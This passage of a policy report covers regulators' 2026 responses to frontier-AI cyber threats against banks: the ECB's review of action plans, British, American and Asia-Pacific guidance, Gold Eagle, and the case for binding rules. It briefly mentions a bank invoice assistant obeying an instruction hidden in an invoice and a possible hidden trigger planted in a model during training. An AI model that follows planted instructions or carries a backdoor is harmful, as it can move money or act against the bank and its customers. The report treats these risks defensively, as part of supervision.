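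| Evidence | A quarterly statement that patching is on track | Weekly scans by a separate team, with a list of every server that missed its deadline |

A bank can easily hide slow patching in an average. Suppose it patches 380 of the 400 servers in two days and the other 20 in 60 days. The average is 4.9 days, which looks good, but an attacker has two months to exploit the other 20. The strong entry therefore requires a list of missed deadlines.

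The strong entry still needs a procedure for testing patches and rolling back bad ones, as the ESAs suggest, and a way to protect the servers until a patch exists.

However, a precise plan can make a careful bank look worse. A bank that promises to act within 48 hours and takes 72 has missed its target, while one that promises to act "as soon as possible" can take three weeks without missing any target. If supervisors punish every missed target, banks will write vaguer plans. Supervisors could instead reject vague entries in the first review and accept an occasional delay if the bank reported it and protected the system in another way.

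### Small banks, software makers and self-described plans

The letter went only to large banks, but smaller ones face the same attackers. The ESRB notes that some of the costs are fixed, such as licences for security tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators. If these come to €2 million a year, they take up 0.1% of a large bank's €2 billion budget but 4% of a small bank's €50 million budget. Asking less of the small bank lowers its costs but doesn't make its systems harder to attack. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to cover AI, so that banks can respond together. For example, several small banks could jointly pay for one team to scan their software.

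Patch deadlines also depend on companies that the bank doesn't control. Suppose attackers start using a flaw on the day it becomes public, the software's maker needs ten days to release a patch, and the bank installs it two days later. The bank is exposed for 12 days, and halving its own time would only reduce that to 11. Buch wants banks to write faster patching into their contracts with technology suppliers. This may work with a small supplier that needs the bank's business, but a small bank is unlikely to win such terms from a global software company.

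This is the strongest argument for the demands, reported by Clancy on 3 December, that European authorities act on large technology companies' poor patching and develop "quick and dirty" answers to AI-driven attacks. Under DORA, the authorities can already question and inspect the companies they have designated as critical. They could ask each one how long it took to patch its last 20 critical flaws, and publish the answers. Banks could then use them to compare suppliers long before December 2027.

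The ECB set the deadline for plans three months and 24 days after its letter, and the models available to attackers improved during that time. But a bank needs time to count its servers and agree a budget, and a plan written in two weeks would probably have resembled the weak entry in the table. Buch had also told banks to act without waiting for the plan.

A more basic limitation is that each bank describes itself. A bank that has forgotten an old website for loan brokers, like those hackers used to reach Korean customers' data, will leave it out of the inventory and therefore out of the plan. Comparing about 110 plans can reveal a bank that has promised much less than the others, but not a gap that all of them share. Supervisors can partly check the plans through on-site inspections and DORA's penetration tests. They could also scan a bank's internet addresses and compare the results with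 its inventory.

### The state of the review in December 2026

The ECB was still reviewing the plans in early December. Buch said in Paris on 7 December that the ECB would share its findings and good practices with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. According to the same article, these findings will likely become a benchmark for smaller banks that the ECB doesn't supervise directly. The plans may therefore affect many more than 110 banks.

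The ECB has not published how many plans it found inadequate or what patch deadlines banks set themselves. The postponed questionnaire, due in February 2027, will let the ECB compare banks' promises with the first few months of results, but those answers will also be self-reported.

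## Responses in Britain, the United States and the Asia-Pacific

Authorities in Britain, the United States and the Asia-Pacific asked banks for much the same improvements as the ECB did. Most made these requests in statements that add no rules and set no deadline for a plan, so their effect depends largely on what supervisors do when a bank ignores them.

### Britain

The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury published a joint statement on 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They wrote that frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at the time only partly supported this, because the simulated networks were small and had no defenders.

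The three authorities want boards to understand the risk well enough to direct the firm's response, and budgets to reflect the danger of running systems that their makers no longer support. They say firms should know which outside software they use, repair flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", consider automated defences, and check whether they have suitable insurance.

The FCA and its partners say in a footnote that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". But British firms must already follow binding rules on operational resilience, which require a bank to identify its important services and decide how much disruption to each is tolerable. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *United Kingdom* (2026), reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules to frontier AI. If a bank left a known flaw open for six weeks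 and an attacker then used it to stop payments for three days, the FCA couldn't punish the bank for disregarding the statement, but it could investigate whether the bank had broken the existing rules. The statement would also make it hard for the bank to claim that it hadn't been warned.

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) brings together British authorities, banks, insurers and market operators. In June it warned that repairs that now take weeks may need to take days, and in some cases hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Many organisations are far slower than that, and the median time for a full fix in Verizon's data was 43 days.

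According to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026), CMORG advises boards to decide in advance how much downtime they will accept for an urgent repair, and staff to agree emergency procedures before they need them. It also recommends that firms treat an AI tool as if it had an administrator's privileged access, and design agents to fail safely. The guidance is voluntary, and firms set their own repair targets according to risk.

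The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, published on 2 September, describes how firms were using frontier AI models and preparing for attacks. Its main finding is that firms are discovering flaws faster than they can deal with them. Even after experts reject a large share of a model's reports, the rest can overwhelm the people who make and test repairs. For example, if a model reports 2,000 possible flaws and experts reject 80% of them, a team that repairs 50 a week would need eight weeks for the remaining 400.

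The order of repairs then matters a great deal. Several firms told the FCA that they now rely less on each flaw's severity rating and look increasingly at the routes an attacker could take, because a model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. If three of the 400 flaws together lead from a public website to the payment server, repairing any one of them closes that route. A team that worked strictly by severity might not reach the three until the eighth week.

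Firms also reported that the choice of model mattered less than what surrounds it, which engineers call the *harness*. This includes the model's tools and permissions, the checks on its results, and specialists who know which computers support which services. The Bank of England published a companion article on the subject the same day, according to TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*. If the firms are right, a bank without access to the newest model can still gain a lot from an older one. However, the FCA relied on what firms told it and published no figures, so readers can't tell from the review how common these experiences are.

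The review creates no rules or guidance either, but it ends each part with questions for firms, such as who is responsible for decisions about frontier AI and where testing patches will delay repairs. The law firm Linklaters expects supervisors to ask similar questions. In November, British regulators followed with their non-binding practices on patching.

### The United States

The Federal Reserve has mostly relied on talking to banks. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that regulators would refine their approach as they learned more about Mythos, according to Kutler and Weldon's *Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Banks of all sizes had told regulators they were worried about getting access to the model. In September, Bowman said that boards and managers should work actively to prevent cyber incidents, but that supervisors should adapt oversight to a bank's size and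 complexity, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

In April, American regulators replaced their guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank suffers a loss because a model is wrong or misused. The new guidance covers conventional fraud and credit models but leaves out generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving banks to decide for themselves how to handle agents. The guidance is weak even for the models it covers, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stated that a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies promised in the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) to ask for the public's views on banks' use of generative AI and agents.

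*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by June, before that consultation had produced rules, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in routine examinations. Their questions included whether a bank had a *kill switch*, a way to stop an AI system at once. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that three top regulators were questioning banks about their advanced models. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese technology, had agents in their cyber defences, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

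The question about Chinese technology is awkward for some banks. Several of the best open-weight models, which a bank could keep as a backup in case it lost access to its main supplier, are Chinese. But the bank couldn't easily rule out that someone had planted a hidden trigger in the model during training.

On 4 November, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. It calls them "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for what American law had called artificial intelligence. So the name doesn't mean the models have reached a new level of ability.

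The OCC (2026) suggests that banks may classify each use by the harm a failure could do, the authority the system has been given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. By this measure, a simple program that is allowed to start payments can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The invoice assistant that obeys a planted instruction is an example, because most of the danger comes from its permission to pay.

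Banks don't have to assess themselves against the OCC's framework, and examiners aren't supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank that knows what its examiner will look for still has a good reason to prepare answers.

### New York's letters and the Gold Eagle clearing house

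New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates many banks and insurers, sent firms two letters on 21 May. One warns about frontier AI, and the other recommends measures for a "heightened" threat environment. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the department defines this as a period when cyber risks are "significantly elevated" and likely to affect a firm's systems, private data or operations. The measures are meant to help firms expose less to attackers, detect threats sooner and recover better, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*.

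Neither letter adds legal requirements, but the department expects firms to take concrete steps, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The word "period" implies that the heightened risk will end, but Buch told European banks that AI had brought a long-term shift. A bank can cancel leave and double its night shift for a month after a specific warning, but not for years, so banks will probably have to make some of the emergency measures routine and drop others.

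The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws, on 14 July. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that join voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It uses frontier AI to help find flaws, check them and coordinate repairs across critical infrastructure, including banking. If ten banks find the same flaw, the clearing house could check it once and send the software's maker one report instead of ten. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that banks depend on cloud companies, fintech partners and open-source software, so a flaw in any of these can quickly affect them.

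GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* says the clearing house can succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. Banks have some reason to hesitate, because the OCC is part of the Treasury. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a tempting target for attackers.

### The Asia-Pacific

Australia's regulators were among the first to write to firms. APRA warned on 30 April that models such as Mythos would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. ASIC followed on 8 May with an open letter calling for faster patching, fewer exposed systems, and tests of whether key controls still worked. The two regulators then held roundtables with the industry. In August, according to Crisanto and colleagues, they published what they had learned, with a preparedness checklist for boards and executives. A checklist helps directors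 who aren't specialists, but a board can confirm that a patching policy exists without knowing how long the patches take.

In a June circular, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that frontier AI lets attackers work at machine speed and scale. This assumption makes the review harder to pass, because a response that would stop a slow intruder may come too late to stop one who moves to other systems within half an hour. The authority also set up a task force of public and private experts to exchange information about threats, and is developing a new test of how well banks respond and recover.

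Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, formed a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore. The taskforce's members share examples of AI in cyber defence and write guidance on detecting and stopping AI-enabled attacks. Separately, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore has published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* for organisations in every sector.

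In Japan, the Financial Services Agency and the central bank jointly and formally asked financial institutions to take short-term measures against the changing threat. The finance minister, who is also responsible for financial services, called for faster patching and better preparation for incidents. The agency has also formed a working group of banks, technology companies and government bodies. The request isn't law, but a bank that ignored it would probably have to explain why to its supervisor.

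The table lists the main measures. Its entries on the legal force of Asia-Pacific measures rely on Crisanto and colleagues, who found that the responses they reviewed worked within existing frameworks instead of adding requirements.

| Authority | Instrument | Date (2026) | Legal force | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | Joint statement | 15 May | No new expectations | Repair flaws faster, with informed boards |
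| CMORG | Guidance | June | Voluntary | Prepare to make repairs in days or hours |
| FCA | Review of firms | 2 September | No new rules or guidance | Find the bottlenecks in repairs |
| New York | Two letters | 21 May | No new legal requirements | Expose less, detect sooner, recover better |
| Treasury, CISA and Department of War | Gold Eagle | 14 July | Voluntary | Share flaws and coordinate repairs |
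| OCC | Framework for examiners | 4 November | Sets no standards for banks | Match controls to possible harm |
| APRA and ASIC | Letters and board checklist | 30 April, 8 May, August | No new requirements | Strengthen and test basic controls |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular and task force | June (circular) | No new requirements | Plan for attacks at machine speed |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Taskforce with banks | By September | Cooperation | Share defensive uses of AI |
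| Japan's Financial Services Agency and central bank | Formal request | By September | No new requirements | Take short-term measures |

### The Financial Stability Board's letter to the G20

Measures like these apply only within national borders, although banks' payments and software cross them. Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, said in May that British banks hadn't yet arranged access to Mythos. He argued that the effects of a cyberattack could spread so far that separate national approaches wouldn't be enough, and in July he called for countries to coordinate tests of frontier models before their release.

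On 28 August, Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20. According to Muncaster, he warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and damage confidence across the market, especially because so many firms rely on a few suppliers. He urged the industry to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. For example, a bank that plans to send its payments through another bank if its own system fails cannot do so if both have lost the same supplier.

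The Board can only advise, but its choice of recipients makes sense because finance ministers, unlike most bank supervisors, can propose laws for software makers and AI developers.

### The case for speeding up existing practice

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed responses in 11 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that authorities were converging. They were asking banks to speed up the familiar work of making decisions, patching, containing intruders and restoring services, rather than writing special cyber rules for AI. The British footnote, the New York letters and the OCC's later framework fit this description well. South Korea, which was not among the 11, is a partial exception because it plans to replace its binding rule on separate networks. The finding is based on what authorities announced, so it doesn't show how strictly their examiners treat banks in private.

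This approach makes sense because most of the controls that would have stopped recent attacks are old, and a new AI rule wouldn't help a bank that hasn't followed the existing rules. Ordinary precautions could have dealt with many of the flaws behind the Mexican break-ins, for example, and inspectors in South Korea found similar neglect.

Detailed rules can also become outdated. South Korea's separation rule made sense in 2013, but it later kept banks from using the strongest models to search their own software. A rule requiring banks to repair flaws strictly in order of severity would have prevented the change that firms described to the FCA. The OCC expects to update its framework regularly, which is easier because the framework isn't law.

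General standards also allow *proportionality*, the principle that a supervisor should ask more of a large or complex bank than of a small, simple one. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, although recent federal guidance did not set rules.

### The case for new rules

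This approach works less well for agents that act on their own. Patching twice as fast doesn't stop an assistant from following an instruction hidden in an invoice. Crisanto and colleagues accept that such systems need additional controls, including a list of the bank's agents, records of what they do, limits on what they can reach, human approval for important actions, and a reliable way to stop them. Banks already apply similar controls to employees and ordinary programs, so the additions could still count as existing practice. But an examiner can enforce them more easily if a rule says they apply to agents, and the American guidance of April expressly excluded agents.

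Bank supervisors also have little direct authority over the companies that build the models. They can ask a bank what it would do if its model failed, but they usually can't inspect the developer. Other parts of government may be able to fill this gap. Kutler and Weldon report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let an American government centre review their models, and the European Commission plans to be able to evaluate models itself in 2027. These reviews could catch a dangerous model before its release, but they wouldn't necessarily test whether a bank could keep working without it. The American order that cut off Fable 5 in June showed that a government can act against a developer within days, but that doing so can interrupt a bank's defences.

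Voluntary guidance has a more basic weakness because a bank pays for its own security while others share the benefit. Suppose better controls cost a bank €2 million a year and cut its annual chance of a serious attack from 3% to 1%. An attack would cost the bank €50 million, and its customers and other banks €150 million. The controls would save the bank an average of €1 million a year, which is less than they cost, even though they would save the bank, its customers and other banks €4 million together. A binding rule with a large enough penalty changes the bank's calculation in a way that advice doesn't, and so can a supervisor who uses existing powers to require more capital from a careless bank.

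Authorities could set a binding goal without prescribing the technology. For example, they could require a bank to show once a year that it can stop any of its agents within five minutes and cancel the payments that agent has scheduled. Such a rule would stay useful as models change and cost a bank with two agents much less than a bank with 2,000. It would not reduce dependence on a single developer, which would require bank supervisors to cooperate with the authorities that oversee AI companies.

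### Whether banks have changed what they do

Some banks have changed their procedures. Firms told the FCA that, besides changing how they choose repairs, they had tried frontier models on limited tasks before using them more widely. Some had also asked suppliers how they find, check and repair flaws. Kutler and Weldon cite a Deloitte article that found many institutions were setting up command centres and deciding who should deal with which flaws. Bank of America has a large programme to repair flaws found by Mythos.

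It is harder to tell whether the authorities caused any of this. Kutler and Weldon published their article on 2 July, less than two months after the British statement, and a bank that has just found hundreds of flaws in its software has reason to act even without guidance from its supervisor. The guidance may have mattered more at banks that had no access to the model and therefore no such list of flaws, but there is little public evidence about them.

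Preparation for failures of banks' own AI seems less advanced. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* reports that in a June survey of 230 banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 72% named kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. The survey doesn't establish CIMCON's conclusion that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could shut down a malfunctioning system, because the 72% combines two different answers and a bank may be reasonably prepared even in its weakest area. The respondents were also individuals, several of whom could work at the same bank.

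None of this evidence shows that banks now repair flaws faster, which is what most of the authorities asked for. A new command centre may speed up decisions without speeding up the testing of patches. Supervisors could measure repair speed by collecting the same figures from each bank every quarter, such as how many critical flaws it had open, how long the oldest had been open and how many repairs had caused an outage. The last figure matters because a bank could otherwise appear to improve by testing its repairs less.
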